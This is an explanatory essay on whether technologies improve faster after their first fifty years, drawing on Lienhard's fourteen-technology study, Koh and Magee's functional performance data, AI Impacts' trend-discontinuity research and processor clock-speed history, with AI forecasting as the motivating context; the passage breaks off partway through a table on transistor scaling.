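# Do technologies improve faster in their second half-century? Historical cases and the limits of trend extrapolation

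## What it means for a technology to speed up, and how to measure it

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines will be able to do, and when. Its most common method is trend extrapolation, which fits a line to past measurements of a technology and extends it into the future. The line will be too high if the technology improves more slowly in its later decades than in its early ones, and too low if it improves faster.

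Artificial intelligence (AI) is now twenty years into its second half-century, if one dates the field, as historians usually do, from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Some forecasters have assumed that the pace of past decades will continue, as the economist Hanson did in *AI Progress Estimate* when he put human-level machines probably a century or more away. A forecast that projects the pace of the first fifty years fails if the pace of the next fifty differs. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) includes the same condition. Knowing what fraction of the progress towards human-level AI researchers have made in a given number of years gives an arrival date only if one also knows whether the rate is constant.

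The historical record can show how other technologies progressed after their first fifty years, but we first have to decide what to measure, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

### Rates, doubling times and acceleration

A performance metric is a measure of how good a technology is, such as lumens per watt for a lamp or cycles per second for a processor. Researchers tend to prefer ratios. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) describes the usual metric as output divided by price or another constraint, such as volume. Building a bigger machine does not by itself raise a metric of this kind.

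The improvement rate is the percentage by which the metric improves each year, and the doubling time is how long the metric takes to double at that rate. Suppose that after t years the metric stands at R times its starting value. Then:

yearly improvement rate = R^(1/t) − 1

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln R

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For a metric that improves as it falls, such as cost per watt, R is the old value divided by the new one.

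Researchers often write the same relationship as continuous growth. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use Q(t) = Q₀ × exp(k(t − t₀)), where Q is performance, Q₀ is its value at the starting date t₀, and k is a constant that differs between technologies. In terms of the ratio R above, k is ln R divided by the number of years elapsed. At slow rates, k is close to the yearly percentage, so 7% a year corresponds to a k of 0.068. The gap is larger at fast rates, and a metric that doubles every year has an improvement rate of 100% but a k of only 0.69.

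A metric that starts at 1 and improves by 7% every year for a century has a doubling time of a little over ten years.

| | Years 0 to 50 | Years 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1 | 29.5 |
| Value at the end | 29.5 | 868 |
| Absolute gain | 28.5 | 838 |
| Growth | about 29-fold | about 29-fold |
| Improvement rate | 7% a year | 7% a year |

A technology that improves by 7% a year for a century gains about 29 times as much in its second 50 years as in its first. It has not accelerated, because acceleration means a rise in the rate of improvement, though people who lived through both halves would probably think it had. On a chart with an ordinary vertical scale, the technology seems to improve very little for decades and then very quickly. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, its progress is a straight line, which would bend upward only if the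 technology accelerated.

Seven per cent is a fairly modest pace. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites measurements by Magee's group that run from 3.1% to 65% a year, depending on the technology. Over fifty years the lowest of those rates multiplies a metric less than fivefold, and the highest multiplies it about 75 billion times. Because the rates compound, a small error in the rate can lead to a large error in forecasting how far a technology will improve or when it will reach a given level.

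The word "acceleration" can be confusing even in technical writing. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial civilisations, divides ln 2 by the doubling time, which gives exactly the constant k above, and calls the result the average rate of technological acceleration. If a civilisation's technology kept doubling every five years, k would stay at 0.14. The technology's absolute gains would grow each year, so the label is somewhat justified. But by that definition every steadily improving technology is always accelerating, and asking whether any of them speeds up in its second half-century becomes meaningless.

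A more useful procedure is to fit one slope before a suspected trend break and another after it, then divide the second by the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts AI models on a common capability scale, does this and finds a break in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 a year to 0.689, an acceleration of about 1.95 times. The paper also compares doubling times, dividing the earlier one by the later one. Kwa and colleagues had reported that the doubling time of AI models' time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) may have fallen from seven months to four, which would be an acceleration of 1.75 times.

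Yearly percentages would have made the speed-up look larger. A seven-month doubling time is growth of about 228% a year and a four-month doubling time is growth of 700%, roughly three times as much. Both calculations are correct, but for fast-moving technologies the ratio of doubling times (or, equivalently, of values of k) is the safer comparison because it reflects the change in slope on a logarithmic chart.

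### Moore's law and the S-curve

Two shapes dominate arguments about technological progress. One is the steady exponential, and its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a pattern in data, with no physical law behind it, and its pace halved early in its history. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to last at least a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. In the terms set out above, the expected improvement rate fell from 100% a year to 41%.

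The other shape is the S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off as the metric nears some physical or economic limit. According to the LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Technological Forecasting*, nobody can tell the early stages of such a curve from an exponential.

On a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, absolute yearly gains are largest in the middle. The yearly percentage gain is highest at the very beginning and falls from then on, even in the years when the technology seems to be taking off. People sometimes argue that a technology is about to speed up because it is entering the steep middle of its S-curve, but they are usually confusing absolute gains with percentage gains.

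Researchers disagree about whether performance follows S-curves. Singh and colleagues hold that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like an S-curve, and that the resemblance disappears in longer records. They point to Clayton Christensen's finding that the flattening he saw in individual components was specific to particular firms. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reviews a 2005 study in which Sood and Tellis looked at 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with intervals of limited improvement between them. This pattern makes two half-centuries hard to compare, because one large step can make either half look fast, depending on which side of the fifty-year mark it falls.

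### Three choices that can reverse the answer

Measuring whether a technology sped up first requires choosing a metric. The dishwasher went on sale in the United States in 1912. Woo and Magee's adoption speeds imply that it took about fifty years to reach a tenth of American households, ten more years to reach three tenths, and another twenty-five to reach half. Adoption was slow at first, then sped up, then slowed again, but we can infer little from this about how quickly the machine itself improved. Across the 18 products in their study, Woo and Magee found that the underlying technology did not improve more slowly in the later stages of adoption, when sales were approaching the limit of the market, so using adoption as a stand-in for performance would show a technical slowdown that did not happen.

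Two performance metrics for the same machine can also show different trends. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing in the 2000s while transistor counts kept rising. Price measures can mislead too. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, built a price index for light from the measured efficiency of lamps and compared it with a traditional price index. The traditional index overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Over roughly 190 years, that is an error of 3.6% to 4% a year, which is larger than the annual improvement rate of the slowest technologies measured by Magee's group.

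Progress in AI is hard to measure because it has no natural metric. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on AI forecasting, contrasts it with climate change, which can be measured by temperature. Without an equivalent measure, AI forecasters long relied on intuition.

Next comes the date of birth. A technology might begin with its first demonstration, its first commercial product or the naming of its field, and decades can separate these. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* offers a reason to expect such gaps: lesser-known advances often precede the famous one, and those in turn often follow a long stagnation. (Its author presents this as an impression from cases, without a rigorous test.)

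The choice of starting date can determine whether a technology appears to speed up or slow down, even when the yearly figures are the same. In a hypothetical case, a metric improves by 1% a year for the thirty years between the first demonstration and the first product, by 8% a year for the next forty years, and by 2% a year after that. Counted from the demonstration, improvement averages 3.7% a year over the first fifty years and 4.4% over the next fifty, so the technology has sped up. Counted from the product, it averages 6.8% a year over the first fifty years and 2% afterward, so the technology has slowed down sharply.

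Possible starting dates for AI include 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their mathematical model of networks of neurons, and 1980, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system to configure customers' orders. AI's second half-century began in 1993 if counted from the first date, but will not begin until 2030 if counted from the second. The conventional date, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, is reasonable, but it marks the naming of the field rather than the arrival of a particular machine.

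The third choice, whether a replacement counts as the same technology, probably matters most. A replacement is a new method that takes over a function from an old one. Magee's group defines a technology as a set of artifacts that fulfil a specific function using a recognisable body of knowledge, so a replacement that uses a different body of knowledge is a new technology with its own k. Under that definition, every method can improve at a constant rate while improvement in the function's performance speeds up, because a method with a higher k overtakes one with a lower k and the best available performance then improves at the higher rate.

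Lighting is the standard example. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* concentrates on it because illumination is the same service whatever produces it. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figures: 2.6 lumens per watt for an electric filament bulb in 1883, 14.17 for a filament bulb in 1990, and 68.28 for a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992. Filament bulbs therefore improved by about 1.6% a year over 107 years. If the compact fluorescent is included, electric lamps improved by about 3% a year.

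That difference falls entirely in the second half-century. Counting the fluorescent lamp adds about 2.7 percentage points a year to the rate after 1933, whatever efficiency the bulb had reached by then, and adds nothing to the rate before. The filament bulb's improvement may well have slowed with age, since the tungsten filament arrived in 1904, according to the US Department of Energy, and Irving Langmuir's gas-filled bulb in 1913, both well within the first fifty years. Progress could therefore appear to slow if we measure only filament bulbs, but hold steady or speed up if we measure lighting as a whole. Over a much longer span, improvement in lighting did accelerate. Nordhaus, quoted by the American economics institute AIER, puts it at 0.0004% a year from the open fire to the Paleolithic lamp and 0.01% a year from there to Babylonian lamps.

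Whether to measure a capability or a particular technical solution depends on what the forecast is for. Writing in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser argued that forecasters who care about risks and benefits want to know what machines can do, however they do it. He added that capabilities are probably easier to predict over the long term than particular solutions, because economic incentives are tied more strongly to capabilities. A firm that owns a filament factory, however, cares more about the future of filament bulbs than about lighting in general.

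Even the broad reading covers only a single function. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) makes a different claim, using a timeline from stone tools to smartphones to show that inventions in general now arrive faster than they used to. Inventions could arrive more and more often while each one improved at a constant or falling rate.

### The first fifty years against the rest

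The basic comparison sets a technology's yearly improvement rate in years 0 to 50 against its rate from year 50 onward. The later stretch is often shorter or longer than fifty years, so total growth will not do as a measure, and one has to compare rates. Write Q₀, Q₅₀ and Q_T for the metric at the start, at fifty years and at the latest measurement, in year T. Then:

acceleration = [ln(Q_T / Q₅₀) / (T − 50)] ÷ [ln(Q₅₀ / Q₀) / 50]

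A result above 1 means the technology sped up, and a result below 1 means it slowed. The steady 7% example gives exactly 1.

The fifty-year dividing line is arbitrary, because a trend can break at any age. A metric that improved by 2% a year for seventy years and by 10% a year for the next thirty would average 6.7% a year over its second half-century, though it never improved at that rate in any single year. Where yearly data exist, the date of the break is more informative than the two half-century averages.

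Noise also makes a change of pace hard to detect. In *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, Patricio and Baudisch (2026) studied nearly two centuries of annual gains in life expectancy in the countries that held the world record, looking for dates at which the average gain or its variability shifted. They found no evidence that the average gain had changed, although many researchers had read a recent flattening as a sign that human lifespan was nearing its limit. The variability had changed several times and was lowest in recent decades. Longevity is not a technology in the ordinary sense, but anyone who judges a technology's pace by the look of a curve can likewise mistake noise for a change in pace. The risk is particularly high for AI, because so few years have passed since 2006 that one unusual stretch could dominate the rate measured for that period.

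## Long records of many technologies: constant rates and their exceptions

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, compared the improvement rates of fourteen technologies, the oldest of them the mechanical clock. He argued that an established technology keeps improving at the rate it started with, but that technologies born since about 1832 have started at higher and higher rates. If he was right, a technology should improve about as fast in its second fifty years as in its first, and progress in the function it serves will speed up only when a newer technology takes over.

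### Lienhard's fourteen cases

Lienhard included a technology only if it was too complex for a few inventions to perfect. Its performance metric also had to be one that engineers had clearly been trying to raise and that was limited only by their ingenuity and the supporting technology available. He therefore excluded size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the weight of ships, but kept the depth of wells because people drilled deeper to find more oil.

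Lienhard also uses two rules to decide when a record ends. He counts a technology as "replaced" when a new development changes the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping did with the mechanical clock. He counts it as "complete" when inventors can no longer improve it indefinitely. His example is the thermal efficiency of steam power (the share of the fuel's heat that a plant turns into useful work), which by 1979 had been constrained by physical limits for a century.

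To each record he fitted the equation

Q = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

Q is the metric in year t, Q₀ is its value in the starting year t₀, and n is the factor by which it grows in thirty years, which Lienhard took as the length of an engineer's inventive career. He argued, partly on psychological grounds, that engineers and the public come to expect a certain amount of improvement from a device and will neither demand nor absorb more within a generation. The formula is the steady exponential again, with k equal to ln n divided by 30. Lienhard also gives a time constant, 30 / ln n, the number of years the metric takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72).

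Lienhard built five of the cases himself and took four from the *Guinness Book of World Records*. Four more came from *Parameters of Technological Growth* (1973), in which Starr and Rudman proposed a similar equation. In their equation, the time constant depends on a technology's likely payoff, the priority society gives it and the resources available, but they did not quantify these influences. The last case, the number of components on a chip, came from an article by Robert Noyes. The right-hand column below converts Lienhard's figures into yearly improvement rates.

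| Technology | Metric | Years | n (growth per 30 years) | Time constant (years) | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 45.1 | 2.3% |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 3.1% |
| Human flight | Maximum height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 31.0 | 3.3% |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 48.5 | 2.1% |
| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 32.5 | 3.1% |
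| Refrigeration | Coldness (inverse temperature) | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 10.8% |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 24.2 | 4.2% |
| Incandescent light | Lumens per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 6.4% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 13 | 8.0% |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Maximum height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 4.5 | 25% |
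| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Computers | Bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 10¹² | 1.1 | 151% |
| Chips | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 × 10⁹ | 1.4 | 104% |

Lienhard's fitted values for the steam engine can easily be checked by hand. In 1767 the engineer John Smeaton measured the coal consumption of Newcomen engines at Newcastle, which Lienhard converts to an efficiency of 0.63%. Alban's engine of 1843 reached 14.23%, or 22.6 times as much. Lienhard supposed that Smeaton's engines dated from between 1718 and 1767, so he dated them to the midpoint, 1742. Over the 101 years from 1742 to 1843, the improvement factor per 30 years, n, is 22.6^(30/101), or 2.52, and the yearly rate is 3.1%. Both are very close to his fitted values.

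If we date the first figure to 1767 instead, when Smeaton took his measurements, n rises to 3.4 and the yearly rate to 4.2%. The record has only one number for the steam engine's first 50 years, and the date of that number is a guess, so we can't tell from it whether the engine improved faster in its second half-century.

### Does an established technology keep its rate?

Lienhard called it "unwaveringly true" that a technology improves at a constant rate, but steam looks like an obvious exception. His equation would reach 100% efficiency in 1911 if extrapolated, but no engine can turn all of its heat into work. Progress slowed after about 1850. Efficiency improved by 1.1% a year between Alban's engine and a 1902 plant that reached 26.8%. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) puts steam turbines at about 40% in 2000, which implies roughly 0.4% a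 year over the twentieth century.

Lienhard does not count this as a change of rate because he considers steam efficiency complete from about 1850. That fairly describes the physics, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because someone extending the line in 1845 would have needed to know that completion was about five years away.

The replacement rule removes accelerations in the same way. Lienhard measured refrigeration by how far the inverse of the lowest achievable temperature exceeded the inverse of room temperature. On his data this metric improved by 12.2% a year from 1860 to 1908 and by 7.8% a year from 1908 to 1932, so progress with the established methods slowed after roughly fifty years. Then physicists learned to cool materials by magnetising and demagnetising them, and by 1937 the metric was about 160 times its 1932 value. With magnetic cooling included, the rate from 1908 to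 1937 was 27% a year. Refrigeration as a whole therefore improved faster in the second half-century even though the old methods slowed, but under Lienhard's rule the speed-up counts as part of a different technology. Aircraft had a similar effect on travel when they overtook ground transport after the First World War.

Lienhard also applies his rule for what counts as a new technology unevenly. He counts a clock with an electrical element as a new technology, yet his land-transport series runs from steam cars through railways and petrol cars to Craig Breedlove's jet car of 1965. His figure for incandescent light, 6.4-fold growth every thirty years, would have made lamps about 140 times as efficient between 1880 and 1960, but Nordhaus's measurements show filament bulbs improving only 5.5-fold in 107 years. Starr and Rudman's curve probably included fluorescent or other lamps, which Lienhard's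 rule would count as replacements.

Lienhard's prime example of constancy was the land speed record, to which he fitted a steady growth rate of 2.1% a year. The record rose much less evenly than that. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects historical evidence relevant to AI, found that it was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. In percentage terms, growth went from less than 0.6% a year to at least 27%. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), also by AI Impacts, identifies plateaus in the record of 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970.

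Clocks show the same thing over a longer period. Lienhard's measure of accuracy is the number of days a clock runs before it is one second out. The astronomer James Bradley's clock managed 9.8 days in 1758, Greenwich Observatory's 6.7 days in 1850, and the US Naval Observatory's 66.7 days in 1904. So accuracy made no recorded progress for 92 years and then improved by more than 4% a year for 54. The fitted line is about three times too low in 1758 and nearly four times too high in 1850. (The Greenwich clock may not have been the best of its day, in which case the standstill is partly an accident of which clocks left a record.)

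Lienhard nevertheless reports a correlation of 0.97 for clocks, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line. This is much weaker evidence of a constant rate than it sounds, because almost any quantity that keeps rising will fit a line well on a logarithmic chart. If a metric improved by 2% a year for fifty years and by 6% a year for the next fifty, a straight line through the logarithms of error-free yearly measurements would also have a correlation of 0.97.

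Two of the fastest technologies in the table slowed at about the point where Lienhard's data end. His accelerator data end in 1960, when a twenty-year slowdown began, according to AI Impacts. His chip data end in 1976, after a period in which the number of components roughly doubled every year. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, the capacity of memory chips doubled every eighteen months from the mid-1970s. At that pace n is about a million, compared with 2 billion in Lienhard's table.

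Lienhard's first finding therefore holds only as a loose average. Technologies can stay near a trend line for a long time, but the line is a poor guide to how fast they improve in any particular fifty years.

### Do newer technologies start faster?

For his second finding, Lienhard plotted the time constants against the dates at which the technologies began. They stay at around forty years until the 1830s and then shrink, along the curve

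time constant = 40 × e^(−(starting year − 1832)/35.8)

Lienhard thought that technological improvement had begun to reinforce itself, as engineers who saw faster improvement around them came to demand it. He linked this to Alfred North Whitehead's idea that the method of inventing was itself a nineteenth-century invention, and to the research laboratories and professional engineers that appeared in the same period. S. J. Kline, whose data Lienhard received during the journal's review, had independently dated the start of purposeful research and development to before 1850.

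For a device invented in 1979, the curve gives a time constant of 0.66 years. Lienhard concluded that such devices should improve by a factor of e every eight months, or by a factor of 5 million every decade. That is about 350% a year.

The lithium-ion battery is a good test of Lienhard's projected rate because Koh and Magee date it to the 1980s. They found that the energy stored per kilogram of battery rose 2.8% a year between 1884 and 2005, with no acceleration at the end. The best battery in their data stored 190 watt-hours per kilogram. A few years of improvement at Lienhard's rate would have produced a far better one.

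Lasers did reach such a pace for a while. According to AI Impacts, they raised the highest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the sixteen years after 1960. That is an e-fold gain about every eight months, faster than the rate on Lienhard's curve for a technology that began in 1960. Progress then stopped for nineteen years.

Patents can be used to estimate improvement rates for a wider range of technologies. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a correlation of 0.76 between a field's measured improvement rate and a measure combining the importance and immediacy of its patents. Magee's group later made better predictions using centrality, which is roughly how well connected a field's patents are in the citation network. Singh and colleagues used centrality to estimate rates for 1,757 fields covering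 97% of US patents. Their estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for network management software.

If 228.8% is an ordinary yearly percentage, the fastest field improves by a factor of e every ten months, which is slower than Lienhard projected. If it is a value of k, the same improvement takes about five months, which is faster than he projected. Either way, Lienhard projected his pace for new devices in general, and at best a few kinds of software achieve it.

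Lienhard's curve rests on fourteen points, only four of them before 1832, although he described it as an empirical fact drawn from "an enormous amount of data". One of those four, for altitude, is doubtful. Balloonists rose from 84 feet to 9,000 feet within a few weeks in 1783, and by Lienhard's account they got little higher for the next century and a half, until fliers had breathing equipment. The growth he measured runs from 1923 to 1957, yet his table dates the technology from 1792. Had he dated it from 1923, its time constant of 31 years would have been ten times what his curve predicts.

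The later cases also involve different kinds of technology. Clocks, engines and wells come early in the table, while radio, particle accelerators, computers and chips come late. Electronics may improve faster than machinery regardless of when each was invented.

### A century of information and energy

Koh and Magee's data can separate the two explanations, because they cover information and energy technologies over the same decades. Koh and Magee sorted technologies by function and measured how well people could store, transport or transform information or energy by any available method. They applied this approach to information in an earlier paper and then to energy, for which they fitted exponentials to the highest value reached in each period. R² is the share of the variation in a metric's logarithm that the fitted line accounts for.

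| Function | Information: yearly rate | R² | Energy: yearly rate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 20.8% to 26.2% | 0.92–0.94 | 2.8% to 3.7% | 0.77–0.95 |
| Transport | 18.9% to 19.1% | 0.88 | 4.3% to 13.2% | 0.78–0.93 |
| Transformation | 30.9% to 36.8% | 0.94–0.95 | 4.6% to 6.4% | 0.74–0.98 |

The main series for information storage and energy storage both begin in the 1880s. Lienhard's curve gives an improvement rate of roughly 10% a year for technologies that began around then. Information storage improved about twice as fast as that and batteries less than a third as fast, so the starting date explains very little here.

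Koh and Magee instead point to physics and design. Converting or moving energy always loses some of it, while Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that information can travel without loss. Engineers can also divide an information system into parts and improve each one separately, which is harder with an engine. Magee (2008) adds in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* that research budgets do not explain the gap. Annual spending on turbines and on chips was similar in 1965, at $150 million and $125 million, but chips improved by about 35% a year and turbines by 4%. Drug companies' annual spending rose from $150 million in 1965 to $51 billion in 2004, but their metric improved by less than 1% a year.

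Magee also rejects the idea that energy technologies improve slowly because they are old, since the differences in rate are visible from the beginning. If he is right, a technology's age is a poor guide to how fast it improves. In a passage quoted on the Nintil blog, Koh and Magee also conclude that such steady rates should make us hesitate to accept clear breaks between technological eras. That caution would apply to a break in 1832.

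Lienhard's psychological explanation also looks weak. Koh and Magee argue that engineers working to meet a known rate, as the chip industry arguably did with Moore's law, cannot explain trends that nobody had noticed before. They suggest instead that each improvement builds on everything known so far, so gains stay proportional to the level already reached. Steady exponential improvement also requires continued funding, which they expect as long as better performance wins customers.

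Their test is limited evidence that the rates were constant, because it compared the exponential only with a straight line on an ordinary scale. The exponential fit much better. For engine power per litre, for example, its R² was 0.98, compared with 0.45 for the straight line. But hardly anyone who doubts constant rates believes that technologies improve by equal absolute amounts. A more demanding test would have allowed the exponential's growth rate to change slightly partway.

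Koh and Magee's own results include a slowdown that such a test might have detected. Engine power per dollar has a fitted rate of 6.4% a year between 1896 and 2002, with an R² of 0.74, yet they report very little progress in the last sixty years of that period. They suggest that requirements for fuel economy, quietness and clean exhaust added to costs. This is the only clear sign of saturation they see in fourteen metrics. Similarly, the efficiency of converting chemical into mechanical energy fits an exponential of 1.3% a year, with an R² of 0.95, although improvement in steam, the longest-running example, slowed from about 3% a year to less than half a per cent.

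Magee's group later studied a wider sample of 28 technological domains in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014). They found a high-quality fit between the logarithm of performance and time in every domain, but an equally good relationship between performance and the number of patents in fewer than half. Performance kept improving exponentially even in domains where patenting did not grow exponentially, which suggests that exponential improvement does not depend on an ever-increasing rate of invention.

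Their basic threshold for a good fit was an R² above 0.7, supplemented by statistical tests and confidence intervals. The threshold alone is lenient, since a metric that did not change for fifty years and then improved at a steady rate for the next fifty would have an R² of 0.8. Good fits across 28 domains are good evidence that the exponential is a useful summary, but not that the slope stayed the same. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the forecasts of such laws for 62 technologies and wrote that nobody had rigorously tested the laws before. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* re-examines Koh and Magee's information series and, as its title indicates, disputes that the exponential was steady.

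The group's better argument against expecting S-curves uses Moore's original data on chips. Magee fitted a logistic curve to the data and got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008 the actual number was around a billion.

Singh and colleagues describe long-run improvement as a random walk around an exponential, meaning that each year's gain is a fixed average plus random variation. Average rates can therefore differ a good deal between half-centuries even if nothing underlying has changed. If the average gain is 3% a year and chance moves individual years up or down by about 10 percentage points, the averages for the first and second fifty years will typically differ by around 2 points. Chance alone could thus explain why a technology improved by 2% a year in its first half-century and 4% in its second.

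The studies disagree more fundamentally about what improves at a constant rate. Lienhard and Singh's group assign a steady rate to each method. Koh and Magee assign it to the function the methods serve, and they report that alternating-current power lines showed signs of saturation while direct-current lines continued the overall trend. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a function's improvement speeds up when faster-improving methods overtake slower ones. Its rate can stay constant through several replacements only if the old methods slow down or the new ones improve no faster.

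Koh and Magee's data include both steady trends and changes in slope. Batteries moved from lead-acid to lithium with no visible bend in the trend. However, they concede in a footnote that the trend in power transport changed slope when electricity replaced ropes, belts and shafts. Mechanical transmission improved by 0.7% a year and electrical transmission by 13.2%.

### Jumps, new rates and plateaus

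A group that looks for breaks in trends will find more of them. In the 2022 survey of major advances discussed earlier, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts observed that progress often speeds up after a major advance, with performance doubling in less time than before. The speed of crossing the Atlantic under sail doubled in roughly 300 years. Under steam it doubled in about 50, and aircraft then doubled it twice in less than 40. Conventional explosives gained 20% in energy per unit of mass in the century before 1945, but within fifteen years of the first nuclear weapon, newer devices were a thousand times as energy-dense as that weapon.

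He attributes the short bursts to the many easy improvements that a first version leaves undone. He is less sure why some increases last for decades, and he considers this pattern less robust than others he describes. Computer hardware is his main counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes of underlying technology. Telecommunications, another of his examples, may not show a break. Its performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it, but he notes that a smooth curve with a steadily rising rate can fit the whole record of more than 150 years.

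Estimates of the rate before a speed-up can also be unreliable. Korzekwa gives an average doubling time of about ten years for the intensity of artificial light from 1800 to 1945, which is around 7% a year. Grace (2020), reporting on the same organisation's research, puts the earlier rate at about half a per cent, most likely because Korzekwa's period includes the explosive flash lamps of 1943 and Grace's ends before them. Progress sped up enormously on either estimate, but the rise to Grace's later average of 90% a year is about thirteenfold from Korzekwa's rate and about 180-fold from Grace's.

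Grace's report covers a search of 38 trends for discontinuities, events that put a metric at least ten years ahead of its previous trend. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. Such a jump need not change the later rate of progress. The Egyptian pyramids raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Still, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

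Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the clearest late acceleration in the set. Physicists discovered them in 1911, and the record for the highest temperature at which one worked then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1986 and 1987 researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors, and the rate rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. It rose so little over the next 27 years that AI Impacts classes the period as a plateau. An average over the second half-century would show a strong speed-up, although most of the gain came in about two years.

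Long pauses like this are common. In eleven series, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. He judged these by eye and did no statistical analysis. But Lienhard had treated several of the same series as improving steadily, including steam-plant efficiency and the altitude record, which has not been broken since 1970. If plateaus really last this long, a fifty-year average will often depend on how many plateau years it includes.

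### Which technologies leave a record

None of these samples is random. AI Impacts chose trends that people had suggested as likely to contain jumps, and it treats its frequencies as an upper bound. Lienhard's choices favor smoother trends because he excluded the size of ships and buildings. He had a sensible reason, but these are some of the most erratic records available. Grace found that size trends had more than five discontinuities each, compared with an average of about two.

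Survivorship bias may matter even more. A technology gets a hundred-year record only if people keep improving it and measuring its performance, so abandoned technologies rarely appear. Koh and Magee's approach partly addresses this, since a functional series can include displaced technologies such as mechanical power transmission. The patent estimates cover almost every field, but they are only a limited solution. The researchers calibrated them on 30 domains with measured rates, and those domains cover less than 15% of US patents, according to MIT News. The method also gives each field a single rate, so it assumes that rates are constant and cannot test whether they are.

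The hardest problem in comparing a technology's first fifty years with its next is the lack of reliable early data. Lienhard labels his figures for clocks before 1450 as speculation. Koh and Magee mostly begin in the mid to late nineteenth century because earlier sources are scarce and unreliable, and they have dependable cost data for energy storage only from after 1945. Their cost data for power lines are weak even for much of the twentieth century.

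Such gaps can create false accelerations. In AI Impacts' data, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look like a leap equal to more than a thousand years of earlier progress, much bigger than the leap from Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, which is famous for transforming the cotton industry. The researchers suspect that their data is missing the machines that came in between.

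## Processor clock speeds: a trend stopped by heat

Chip makers have advertised their processors' clock speeds since the 1970s, so this record has few of the gaps that make older records hard to interpret. Clock speeds rose by roughly a third a year for three decades and then almost stopped rising, although chips kept improving in other ways. Engineers were still publishing forecasts of rapid growth shortly before the slowdown, so we can also check what they assumed.

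### Why smaller transistors allowed faster clocks

A processor works in steps timed by regular pulses from an oscillator. At each pulse, transistors, tiny electrical switches, pass signals along chains of circuits. The signals have to settle before the next pulse arrives, or the result will be wrong. The time between pulses is a clock cycle, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz. A gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. Engineers can raise the clock speed by making each transistor switch faster or by putting fewer switching steps into each cycle.

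Smaller transistors switch faster because they need less electric charge. A transistor's switching time is roughly C × V / I, where C is capacitance (the charge stored per volt), V is voltage and I is current. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how these quantities change when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The US National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calls the result a set of "very convenient scaling properties".

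Suppose every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, the usual step from one generation of chips to the next. The transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so twice as many fit in the same space. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7. Voltage and current also fall to 0.7. Switching time depends on capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7, or 0.7, and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast.

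The power that a switching transistor uses, nearly all of which turns into heat, is

P = C × V² × f

where f is the clock speed. The table gives the factor by which each quantity changes in one generation if the voltage falls as Dennard proposed, and if it stays the same while engineers raise the clock speed anyway.

| Quantity | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
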